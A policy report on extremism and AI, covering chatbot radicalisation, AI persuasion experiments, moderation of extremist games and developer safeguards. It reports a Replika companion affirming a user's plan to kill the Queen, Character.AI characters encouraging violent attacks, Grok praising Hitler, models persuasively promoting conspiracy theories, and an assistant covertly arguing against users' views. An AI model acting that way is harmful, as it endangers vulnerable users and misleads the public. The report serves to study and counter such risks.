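In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, considered seven ways generative AI could contribute to terrorism and called chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, describes how Hall tried Character.AI, an app on which millions of people create and talk to AI characters. One character, supposedly a senior Islamic State commander, tried to recruit him, though its creator had apparently made it as a joke or a provocation.

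Allen also tried some of the characters. One modelled on Julius Evola, an Italian philosopher who called himself a "superfascist", recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a good place to start. Another, whose name alluded to the Christchurch attacker, claimed to be a thermal camera from the future. A moderator can therefore learn little from a character's name about what it will say. Allen found no evidence that committed extremists had made any of the characters.

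*Character Flaws*, a study by the network analysis company Graphika, searched five character platforms in January 2025. None had more than 50 hateful or violent extremist personas among its tens or even hundreds of thousands of characters, even though anyone can make a persona in minutes, at almost no cost and without technical skill. The study also found more than 10,000 chatbots that sexualised minors, mostly on one site, so lack of interest probably explains the scarcity of extremist personas better than strict moderation does. But the study relied on search terms, which would miss coded names, and its count is nearly two years old.

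Personas of murderers seem to be more popular. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) reports that thousands of people have talked to chatbots modelled on serial killers, school shooters and other murderers. It cites the extremism researcher Matt Kriner, who says that would-be attackers have talked to chatbots based on the Columbine killers. They may already have been planning violence, as with the fans of the killer's *Doom* levels.

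Some characters encourage violence without promoting a political programme. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports on a 2026 test in which Character.AI encouraged violent attacks in seven cases, including one where it suggested physically assaulting a politician.

Companies run some of the chatbots that have promoted extremist ideas. CREST, a British centre for security research, lists two examples. A chatbot from the far-right social network Gab denied the Holocaust, and in July 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X. Gab's chatbot is closer to interactive propaganda because Grok is a general-purpose assistant.

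### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he named the Queen as his target. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve it told him that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

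The best account of the case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023). Chail had pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. He said he wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. The judge found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

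Hilliard also found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning with treatment in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

The judge made no finding that the chatbot caused the attempt. Gizmodo reports that prosecutors claimed Chail had not decided to act until he told Sarai, which is hard to reconcile with the date he bought the crossbow. But the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist did not think he had been psychotic, but agreed that the supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Chail said joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive.

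Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Earlier in December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave up the plan, and Hilliard accepted his account. Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. According to Fortune, he had shared his plan only with Sarai, whereas a human friend might have alerted someone.

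Replika had not set Sarai up to argue for any ideology, and the chatbot mostly went along with a plan that Chail already had. Allen thinks a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user and echoes their ideas is a likelier danger in the near term than one built to recruit. The only other case he gives with a possible political side is that of a 17-year-old in France accused of preparing a jihadist attack. The teenager claims that ChatGPT partly radicalised him, though as a defendant he has an obvious reason to say so.

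### What persuasion experiments have found

Research on AI persuasion began with written text. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns, and versions written by OpenAI's GPT-3, on 8,221 Americans. Among people who read nothing, 24.4 percent agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

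In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (2024), Stephane Baele and colleagues asked academics who study extremist groups to judge AI-written extremist texts, and many of the texts passed as real. AI can therefore imitate extremist propaganda, but a perfect imitation of an Islamic State article would presumably persuade no more people than a real one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion through conversation with AI. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In two comparisons, they changed opinions 41 and 52 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

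Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to information about the person added less than half a percentage point on average. Instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Extra training for persuasion made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. An extremist group might therefore not need a leading company's model, but it would need people who could do the training.

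Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism than most political issues are. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes two experiments in which believers explained a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it. More than 2,000 people took part, according to MIT Sloan. Belief fell by 16.8 points out of 100 in one experiment and by 12.3 in the other.

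In a later paper, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect survived when participants knew the AI was trying to persuade them, and when the AI sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts or evidence. This suggests that the main advantage of a conversational character is that it can address the player's own reasons. A game could do some of that by asking one question and generating one reply.

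AI can also spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
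| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. An extremist using such a model might get a character that debunks the propaganda. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and GPT-4o without the accuracy rule promoted theories about as well as they refuted them, or better. Gemini 3 Pro moved belief more when it argued against a theory, and so did GPT-4o when it had to be accurate. Talking to the four newest models made participants at most slightly more willing to share posts supporting the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

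In all these studies, the researchers chose the subject of the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters to use for their own purposes. For some, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

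After eight weeks, opinions in the stealth group had moved by 0.034 of a standard deviation. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten participants in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, and most of the others saw only a remark or two. The group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

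### From paid volunteers to extremist audiences

The main reason to doubt that these results carry over to extremism, identified by Velez and colleagues, is that researchers pay participants to talk. Someone who finds a neo-Nazi chatbot can close it after one reply. Unlike an assistant, a game can require a conversation before the player reaches the next level. That would ensure the subject comes up, but it wouldn't hold the player's attention, since many players skip dialogue and anyone the character disgusts can quit.

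How easily people are persuaded also depends on the issue. Few Americans have strong feelings about universal basic income, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues chose people who were undecided, but most people already reject killing members of a minority. We have no experiment in which an AI tried to persuade ordinary people that such killing is justified, and an ethics committee would be right to refuse one about a real group.

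But an extremist chatbot could start by arguing for the claims about facts behind its ideology, such as the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory, rather than for killing. AI can change beliefs of that kind, and false beliefs can increase prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, cites a British experiment in which 57 people became more prejudiced against Jews after exposure to a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experiment was very small, and prejudice is far from support for murder.

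Two studies measured support for violence, but neither shows whether a hostile chatbot could increase it in people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), AI conversations meant to reduce hostility between parties did not change how far participants justified political violence. Most already rejected it, so there was little support left to reduce. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) describes persuasion that slightly raised support for violent protest, but the targets were other AI agents, which may behave quite differently from people.

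The effects might also build up or fade. Most experiments involve a single conversation, but someone attached to a chatbot could talk to it every day for months. Chail talked to his every day for three weeks. Velez and colleagues found no sign that their effect grew over time, but the doses were tiny. Nobody appears to have tested months of openly ideological conversation.

The experiments provide the least evidence about sympathisers, who are the most likely users. Most of the models argued against participants' views or tried to persuade undecided people, whereas an extremist persona would more often agree with its user. Allen cites a study suggesting that agreeable chatbots can make people's attitudes more extreme and increase their overconfidence. Agreement could matter most to someone who already justifies violence and is deciding whether to act, but average opinion scores would barely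 reflect that effect.

As a rough estimate, suppose a conversational character were 50 percent more persuasive than static propaganda, about the gain in Hackenburg and colleagues' better result. Wolfowicz and colleagues estimated that a single exposure increases radical attitudes by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which would become 0.12. The average person would then hold more radical attitudes than about 55 percent of people after exposure, instead of 53 percent. Total influence would rise as much as it would with a 50 percent larger audience. But the true effect of a single exposure may be zero, and no one has measured how much more persuasive conversation is than static propaganda for extremist content.

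### Talking people out of extremist beliefs

Counter-extremism workers can use the same ability. In workshops held by Kelley and colleagues, specialists expected AI to help them write persuasive replies to propaganda. The closest thing to a trial is a study by Rabb and colleagues, which the Anti-Defamation League published. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed their belief with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to refute it. Others talked to the model about working from home, or read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

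Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than after the one about working from home, and 9.3 points more than after the warning. The conversations worked about as well on antisemitic theories as on the ordinary ones in the 2024 experiments. About half the effect remained a month later.

Average feelings towards Jews did not change significantly, probably because most participants did not dislike Jews to begin with. Among the 266 who did, favourability rose by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control conversation. Correcting a factual belief therefore reduced a prejudice, but in a simpler comparison a month later the difference was no longer statistically significant. The conversations also worked less well on the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants, the people a counter-extremism programme would most want to reach.

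The benefit may also be limited to the claim discussed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI lowered belief in false claims but did not give people a lasting ability to recognise other false claims.

A debunking chatbot also needs willing users. Rabb and colleagues have put one on a public website, but a committed antisemite has little reason to visit it. They suggest building such chatbots into search engines and social media, or having people whom believers trust recommend them. Nobody appears to have tested the method on members of violent groups. Programmes that help people leave such groups would be a sensible place to test it first, because their clients have already agreed to talk to someone.

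## How platforms and governments restrict extremist games

As games become cheaper to make, the cost of getting them to players matters more, and companies and governments largely control that cost. Companies that host games moderate them by deciding which to carry and which to delete. Governments can order these companies to remove material, and some can fine those that handle complaints badly.

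### The steps of moderation

Valve, which owns Steam, tells developers not to publish "speech that promotes hatred, violence or discrimination against groups of people", as Lead Stories pointed out in May 2026. But in 2018 Valve announced that it would allow everything onto Steam except illegal games and "straight up trolling". A legal game that sincerely promoted racism could stay under the 2018 policy but not under the hate speech rule, and developers have to guess which one Valve's staff will apply.

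Roblox bans content that supports or glorifies any terrorist or extremist organisation or individual, according to its *2025 H2 California Terms of Service Transparency Report*, a filing with the state's attorney general. It also has a standard on sensitive real-world events, which should let moderators delete a recreation of a real massacre even if its builder has no political agenda.

Valve evidently reviews at least some games before their release on Steam. Ramazashvili's *Steam blocks This Game Is Not Real release* describes a Japanese horror game that failed Valve's review in 2026, after about 24,000 people had added it to their wishlists. GamesRadar+'s *Dev baffled as Valve pauses their Steam release* reports that Valve also held up a game to inspect crude models of naked body parts. These cases contradict heise's *Federal Network Agency vs. Steam*, which reports that developers can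 put a game on Steam without Valve actively approving its content.

A platform can also compare each upload with files it has already removed. Software calculates a short code, or hash, from the upload and looks for it in a list of hashes of the removed files. Exact matching takes little computation and almost never flags the wrong file, but changing a single character in a file changes its hash. After the 2019 Christchurch attack, Meta reported 800 different versions of the video of the attack in circulation. Looser matching methods for pictures and video tolerate small changes. Capital Brief, an Australian news site, reports that Google used only exact matching for terrorist material although the looser methods were available.

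Scans look for forbidden content in files that nobody has seen before. According to Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), AI tools check every game on the platform when its builder publishes or updates it. They examine images of 3D objects taken from several angles, and compare text with keyword lists and passages that moderators have already removed. Scanning program code helps much less, because the code of a game like *SA Mann*, the neo-Nazi copy of *Pac-Man*, would look much like that of any other copy.

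Player reports are meant to catch what the software misses. Roblox received 409,852 reports of illegal content from EU users in 2025. It processed none of them by purely automated means, and the median processing time was under an hour, which leaves moderators little time to play a reported game. Only 62 reports came from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law.

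Reporting tools can also make hateful content harder to remove. According to Wccftech, a technology news site, the game designer Nathalie Lawhead reported two Steam reviews containing antisemitic comments. Valve's moderators cleared them, and Steam doesn't let a developer report a cleared review again unless its author edits it. Lawhead had to ask someone she knew at Valve to remove them.

A company can delete a game, stop selling it while buyers keep their copies, block it in one country, hide it from searches and recommendations, or ban its developer. In 2018 Valve took just under a week to withdraw *Active Shooter*, in which the player could be the gunman in a school shooting. According to Fortune (2018), Valve objected less to the game than to its developer, whom it had already removed under other names. A year later Valve decided before release not to distribute a game about rape (Morris,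 2019, *‘Rape Day’ Video Game Pulled From Distribution by Steam*).

### Why games are harder to judge than posts

A moderator can read a post in seconds but may need to play a game for an hour to understand its meaning. Reviewers who rely on screenshots can therefore miss extremist games and wrongly flag others. A screenshot of *KZ Manager* might show little more than prices and menus. Players discover its worst idea, that the public rewards murder, by running the concentration camp. A screenshot of *Wolfenstein 3D* is full of swastikas, although the player's task is to kill Nazis.

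Games also change after approval. Nijm has added two major updates to *Fursan al-Aqsa*, and developers on Steam can generally update a released game without a new review. In player-built worlds, players may supply the extremist content. Roblox now uses software to find servers where people break the rules inside an otherwise harmless game.

When game characters generate their dialogue with AI, platforms have no fixed script to approve. According to Sumability's *Valve Implements New AI Rules on Steam, Requiring Disclosure and Guardrails*, Valve requires developers to have safeguards that stop such AI from producing illegal content, and players can expect a way to report that content. Most hateful speech is legal in the United States, so the safeguards don't have to block it there.

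Generative tools weaken hash matching in particular, because a coding agent can produce another version of a game with new code, artwork and title that no hash of the old version will match. Lists of known files therefore work best against old games that people keep uploading unchanged, which make up much of what archives have to deal with.

### *Plantation Simulator*

Valve's biggest recent failure involved none of these difficulties. The store page for *Plantation Simulator*, by the developer FzzyBzzy, described the whipping of Black workers and warned that too much of it would kill them, in obvious conflict with Steam's hate speech rule.

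The game came out on 12 May 2026 and was on sale for nine days before it drew widespread criticism. FzzyBzzy then released a patch that replaced the Black workers with white women in bikinis, whom the player could kiss. The store page no longer mentioned whipping. Buyers who had wanted the original complained that the developer had lied to them, and the reviews fell to "Mostly Negative", according to Lucas's *Racist Plantation Simulator That Trolled Other Racists Removed From Steam*. Other critics still wanted the game removed for its racism.

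On 24 May FzzyBzzy announced that the game had said what it needed to say and asked Valve to take it down. Valve removed it two days later. Kotaku, a games news site, contacted Valve several times but got no answer.

Lucas thinks the developer was mocking racists. That may be true, but nothing in the original version made racism its target. The game met this report's definition of targeted hate for nine days, until a patch removed the whipping and left a crude joke. A moderator who first opened it on 22 May would not have seen the whipping, so platforms need to keep copies of earlier versions to judge complaints fairly.

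In June the German regulator responsible for online platforms, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), opened an investigation of Steam after receiving information from its French counterpart. It is examining whether Steam gave users a proper way to report the game and dealt with their complaints. The investigation doesn't depend on whether the game was illegal, and the game's withdrawal didn't end it.

### Mod sites and archives

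Valve and Roblox can afford large moderation teams, but many mod sites rely on small staffs and volunteers. Mod sites' policies also vary more. In 2022 Nexus Mods, one of the largest sites, deleted a mod that replaced the Pride flags in a *Spider-Man* game and told users who objected that they could close their accounts. Deleted mods can move to a site popular with the far right, so one mod site's rules mostly affect where a mod is available and only sometimes whether it is available.

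Moving a mod to another site still keeps it away from people who were only browsing, but those who follow it there find hundreds of similar mods.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco, lets the public upload files and deals with most problems after someone complains. It aims to preserve material that would otherwise disappear, including offensive material. Historians need old propaganda, and Thompson and Lamphere-Englund could not have checked many of the ETGD's titles without archived copies. The general public has much less need to download a working copy of a neo-Nazi game. Archives could keep such games for approved researchers and leave a public description in their place. They would need staff to decide which games to restrict and which researchers to approve, and a small charity may struggle to pay for that.

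### A screening example

Suppose a store receives 25,000 games in a year, and 100 of them are extremist. Steam received somewhat more games than that in the first 11 months of 2026. An automated check catches 95 percent of the extremist games and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Reviewers then play each flagged game, recognise 90 percent of the extremist ones, and wrongly judge 2 percent of the rest to be extremist.

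| | Extremist games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 24,900 |
| Flagged by the automated check | 95 | 498 |
| Removed after human review | about 86 | about 10 |

Of the games the automated check flags, 84 percent are innocent, even though the check sounds very accurate. A store that removed every flagged game would punish 498 innocent developers to stop 95 extremist ones. Adding human review reduces wrongful removals to about ten games but lets nine more extremist games through.

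The real proportion of extremist games is probably much lower. In 2024, the 16 Steam games listed in the ETGD were about one in 4,600 of the store's games. At that rate, 25,000 games would include five or six extremist ones, and the same check would flag about 500 innocent games to find them. The database was incomplete, but even if it had missed four out of five extremist games, the check would still flag about 19 innocent games for every extremist one.

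False alarms are a familiar problem on Steam. In August 2026, Parker reported in *Dev Calls Steam Branding His Adventure Game Porn 'Humiliating'* that Steam had given an adults-only label to a game rated suitable for 12-year-olds under Europe's age-rating system.

At $25 an hour, with two hours of play per game, reviewing the 593 flagged games would cost about $30,000, and having people play all 25,000 would cost $1.25 million. Steam might be able to afford even that because, unlike free mod sites, it has charged developers $100 per game since 2017. Those fees would come to $2.5 million for 25,000 games, though Steam returns them to developers whose games sell well.

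### AI agents as reviewers

AI agents that play games could make review cheaper. An agent could start a game, try the available actions, record the dialogue and send a moderator screenshots of anything suspicious. If one session used a million tokens of new text, 20 million tokens of re-read text and 100,000 tokens of output, it would cost $18 at the prices assumed earlier, compared with $50 for two hours of a person's work.

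Using agents instead of people to test only the 593 flagged games would save about $19,000, which is trivial for a large company. Agents would be more useful for playing games that the first check did not flag, such as those with innocuous store pages and artwork. Using agents to test all 25,000 games would cost $450,000, about a third of what people would cost.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI agents can recognise hateful content by playing a game. The closest evidence is about ordinary bugs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's repair score fell only slightly when it had to find most of the planted bugs itself, but the worst-affected model's score fell far more. Finding a bug such as a broken door is also easier than deciding whether a game endorses the murders it depicts, because people agree that the door should open.

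Valve writes in its *2025 Transparency Report according to Art. 7.2 of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2026) that it has begun using AI to flag some illegal user content before publication, but that possible terrorist content still requires a high degree of human review. Valve was describing posts and other content that users share, which are easier to judge than games. AI agents should therefore look for evidence and leave the decision to people, at least until someone has measured the agents' errors on satire and war games as well as on propaganda.

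### What the law requires

Germany has some of the strictest laws on extremist symbols. Section 86a of its criminal code bans the public use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including the swastika, with exceptions for purposes such as art, research and education. For years, German authorities did not apply these exceptions to games, so publishers removed swastikas even from games about fighting Nazis. Since 2018, the body that rates games has considered case by case whether an exception applies. The ban covers a game that celebrates the swastika, but not one that uses coded symbols instead.

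Germany can restrict coded games through youth protection rules. Its authority for media harmful to young people put *Heimat Defender* on a list of titles that nobody may advertise or sell where minors could get them. Adults can still obtain listed games. Listing is slow, and the Identitarians' next game needed a separate decision.

Age-rating requirements are broader still. GamesMarket, a trade magazine, reports that Steam removed all games without an age rating from its German store, and that a German youth-protection office counted this as a success. Mein-MMO's *Steam bans 900 games from the German store* reports that more than 900 games disappeared at once, and that some users suspected nobody was left to fill in the forms for older titles, such as one whose original studio had gone bankrupt. A rule like this mostly removes neglected games, because an extremist who wants to reach players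 has good reason to complete the form.

In 2024, Britain's online counter-terrorism police asked Valve to block *Fursan al-Aqsa*, and Valve did so for British users. Valve told Nijm that it had to comply with such requests, 404 Media reported. The police can issue formal notices under the Terrorism Act 2006, but they usually just ask companies to act. Informal requests are quick, but no court examines them, and the developer can appeal only against the company's decision. The Online Safety Act has since required platforms where users share content to deal with illegal material, including terrorist material.

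Since June 2022, national authorities in the EU have been able to order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. Persistent failure to comply can lead to a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Content published for artistic, educational, journalistic or research purposes is exempt. Companies need staff on call to meet the deadline. Roblox's *2026 EU Terrorist Content Online Transparency Report* (2026) describes a direct channel for receiving the orders.

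Valve received 52 such orders in 2025, including 25 from Germany and 23 from Finland. Thirty-two came in November, when Europol organised a day of action on gaming platforms. Valve obeyed all of them and challenged none in court, but it thinks only a minority concerned terrorist content as the law defines it. It says the rest broke other laws or Steam's own rules, so they may have deserved removal anyway. Valve has a motive to play down terrorism on Steam, but its conduct shows that a company with an hour to decide and a large possible fine will usually remove the item first, and may never find it worth challenging the order afterwards.

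The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content. It requires platforms to accept reports, decide on them carefully, give reasons and allow appeals, and regulators can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) issued a preliminary finding that eBay had infringed the act, which eBay could still answer or remedy. Cases move slowly, so an extremist game can appear on Steam and be gone long before one ends. The act is better suited to making a company fix its complaints system, which would help with later games.

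In April 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam to explain how they deal with grooming, extremist propaganda and online hate. Valve, which runs Steam, risked fines of up to AU$825,000 a day if it did not answer, according to PC Gamer's *Australia wants to know how Valve is combating 'extreme-right communities' on Steam*. The fines are for failing to answer, not for hosting extremist games. eSafety had earlier issued Telegram a penalty of AU$957,780 for answering more than five months late.

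The regulator published its findings in October. The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026) reports large gaps, including that Minecraft relies on players to state their own age before they enter servers its developer doesn't moderate. Roblox had added protections after a court-enforceable undertaking. Most of the measures, though, concern strangers contacting children and would do little about a replica of an extermination camp.

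American law protects most extremist games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court gave video games the same protection as books and films. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. A racist shooting game would rarely meet that test. Working with a designated terrorist organisation such as Hezbollah is a crime, so a company that sold Hezbollah's games on the group's behalf could face prosecution, but a game made by an independent sympathiser is generally legal.

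These protections limit the state, so American companies remain free to refuse games. Store rules therefore matter most for American titles, the largest group in the ETGD by country. In Europe too, 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, according to a European Commission finding cited by Agence Europe. In 2025, only one report from EU users to Roblox led to a removal under a member state's law.

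### The free-expression objection

Critics of these restrictions argue, with good examples, that a rule against hateful games will also remove satire, history and the political views of unpopular groups. In April 2019 the Internet Archive reported that French internet police had wrongly identified more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including pages for whole collections of books and recordings. Those notices were not binding, so staff had time to check them, but the one-hour rule would leave much less time.

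Appeals suggest that mistakes are common. By the Commission's count, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years. In 2025, Roblox wholly or partly reversed about 121,000 content removals in the EU, 32 percent of those that users appealed. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so the overall error rate must be lower. If the appeals concerned the roughly two million removals that Roblox reported making on its own initiative in the EU that year, at least 6 percent of those removals were wrong. Most of them probably had nothing to do with extremism, and harder cases such as war games could have a higher error rate.

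Visibility limits can be as damaging as removal. *Gay As A Service Game Hard To Find On Steam* (Parrish, 2026) describes a complaint by Robert Yang, who makes games about gay sexuality. His collection was almost impossible to find on Steam although it had no explicit nudity, while blockbusters with customisable genitals faced no such limit. The largest publishers bring in the most money and have staff to argue with Valve, Steam's owner, so a strict policy may hurt small developers most.

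Defenders of moderation reply that developers have no right to a place in a private store and can publish on their own websites. This is legally true but less convincing in practice, because a PC game that Steam refuses loses most of its potential customers. A better reply is that a ban can be limited to games that endorse violence against civilians or protected groups. This would leave room for *Under Ash*, satire, and mods that merely remove Pride flags, though a store could still refuse those mods for other reasons.

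Procedure matters as much as the wording of the rules. A developer should be told which rule the game broke and in which scene, and be able to appeal to someone who has played it. Governments should put their requests in writing and let developers challenge them. These safeguards would cost companies little for the few hundred games in the screening example. Roblox can't fully review its millions of items, so some mistakes are inevitable, but wrongly deleting a character's hat matters less than wrongly deleting a game.

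### Which measures are worth their cost

Enforcing existing store rules offers the best value. Spending five minutes reading each of 25,000 store pages would take about 2,100 hours and cost $52,000 at $25 an hour. This would have caught *Plantation Simulator*, and it would produce few false alarms because the reader can ask the developer about anything unclear. Extremist developers would respond by toning down their store pages, as KVLT Games did with its politics, but that would also hide their message from some of their audience.

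A game removed from a platform can still be distributed elsewhere. If a game with 5,000 players on Steam moved to its maker's website and only 500 followed, its total influence would fall, but probably by less than 90 percent, because the players who follow are the keenest and may be the most easily influenced. Nobody appears to have tracked what the players of a removed extremist game do next. The maker may also return to the platform, as the teenage neo-Nazis on Roblox did, so platforms have reason to check accounts and their histories as well as files.

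Platforms can improve their reporting tools cheaply. Roblox now lets players capture a whole scene, including the identity of its objects, and point out the problem. This would suit games on any platform, because written complaints rarely show what happened. Platforms should also let people report something again when they have new evidence. Opponents of a game can organise false reports against it, so the number of reports shouldn't decide the outcome.

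A shared database would save each company from repeating the same research. It could list titles, makers, hashes and a short explanation of why each game qualified, and the ETGD already holds much of this. Stores and archives should treat an entry as a reason to review a game, since otherwise one mistake would spread to all of them. The database would have to be closed to the public, or sympathisers could use it as a catalogue. It would catch old titles well but often miss newly generated ones, unless they came from makers already listed.

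Limiting recommendations suits borderline and archived games. The platform stops suggesting a game but leaves it available to anyone who looks for it. Developers have less reason to move to another platform than if their game were removed, and wrongly limiting a game does less harm than wrongly removing it. But developers can't appeal a limit they don't know about, so platforms should disclose it. These limits matter even more for video, where recommendations supply most of the audience.

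Payment restrictions are the least precise. In July 2025, pressure from payment companies led Steam to remove many adult games, and another store, itch.io, hid thousands of titles from its search while it reviewed them. Most extremist games are free, so cutting off payments would not affect them. It could affect games that are sold, such as the whites-only settlement's farming game, which GPAHE exposed. But to stop that game's sales, Valve would have to judge the seller's politics, and it could easily end up restricting unpopular but peaceful groups too. It would be safer for stores to refuse sellers named by a court or on a government's terrorist list, and to show buyers who receives the money from all other games.

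## What AI developers can do to prevent misuse

A company whose AI model writes a game's code or draws its characters can refuse to help while the game is being made, which could raise the cost of making it. A store first sees the game when it is finished. The company also knows what the maker asked for, which a store doesn't, but it may see only part of the game and can't control what the maker does with the files afterwards.

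### The layers of protection

AI developers use several safeguards together, so that one can catch what another misses. The most basic is the usage policy that users accept. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibits using its services for terrorism or violence, including violence based on hate. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. Google's policy of December 2024 bans hate speech and content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Almost any title in the ETGD would violate all three policies.

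Developers then train the model to follow the rules by giving it many harmful and harmless requests and rewarding the responses that comply. The model learns to decline some requests and to help with the acceptable part of others. Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and can block either. OpenAI also looks for misuse after it has happened and works to disrupt organised misuse.

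Developers use several safeguards because any one of them can fail, as an example from biology shows. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, describes an early version of the model that rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when OpenAI had switched off the classifiers. Every version with the full safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Refusal training can evidently weaken between one model and the next, and ordinary users might never notice because another safeguard still blocks the requests.

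The developer can consider an account's history as well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high risk. The developer can also combine warning signs from separate conversations. If these measures aren't enough, it can close the account, though an anonymous user can often open another.

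Companies can also warn each other about extremist material. Kelley and colleagues report that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, held more than 2.3 million hashes of such material in early 2024, covering 408,000 different images, videos and texts. OpenAI (2025) includes hash-matching among its safeguards. But hash lists do little against newly generated games. It would be more useful for an AI company that closes an account over an extremist game to tell game stores the title, where privacy law allows it. Nobody appears to have set up such an arrangement.

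It makes sense for developers to report a user to the police when the user seems to be planning violence, as Jaswant Singh Chail was when he told his chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen. Most extremist games are legal to make in the United States, so there is little reason to report people for making them.

Developers have built their strongest safeguards against dangers other than extremist games. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company most closely tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These priorities are reasonable, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than a racist game, but they mean that protection against extremist games probably depends more on ordinary refusal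 training.

### What tests of extremist output show

OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations modelled on real ones, and measures how often their responses and actions stay within company policy. It runs these tests without classifiers, to check the model's own behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. On requests that combine pictures with text, it did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

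These results are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI warns that even its own scores from different system cards generally can't be compared, because its policies, test questions and grading change. It also chose test conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates overstate how often the models fail in normal use.

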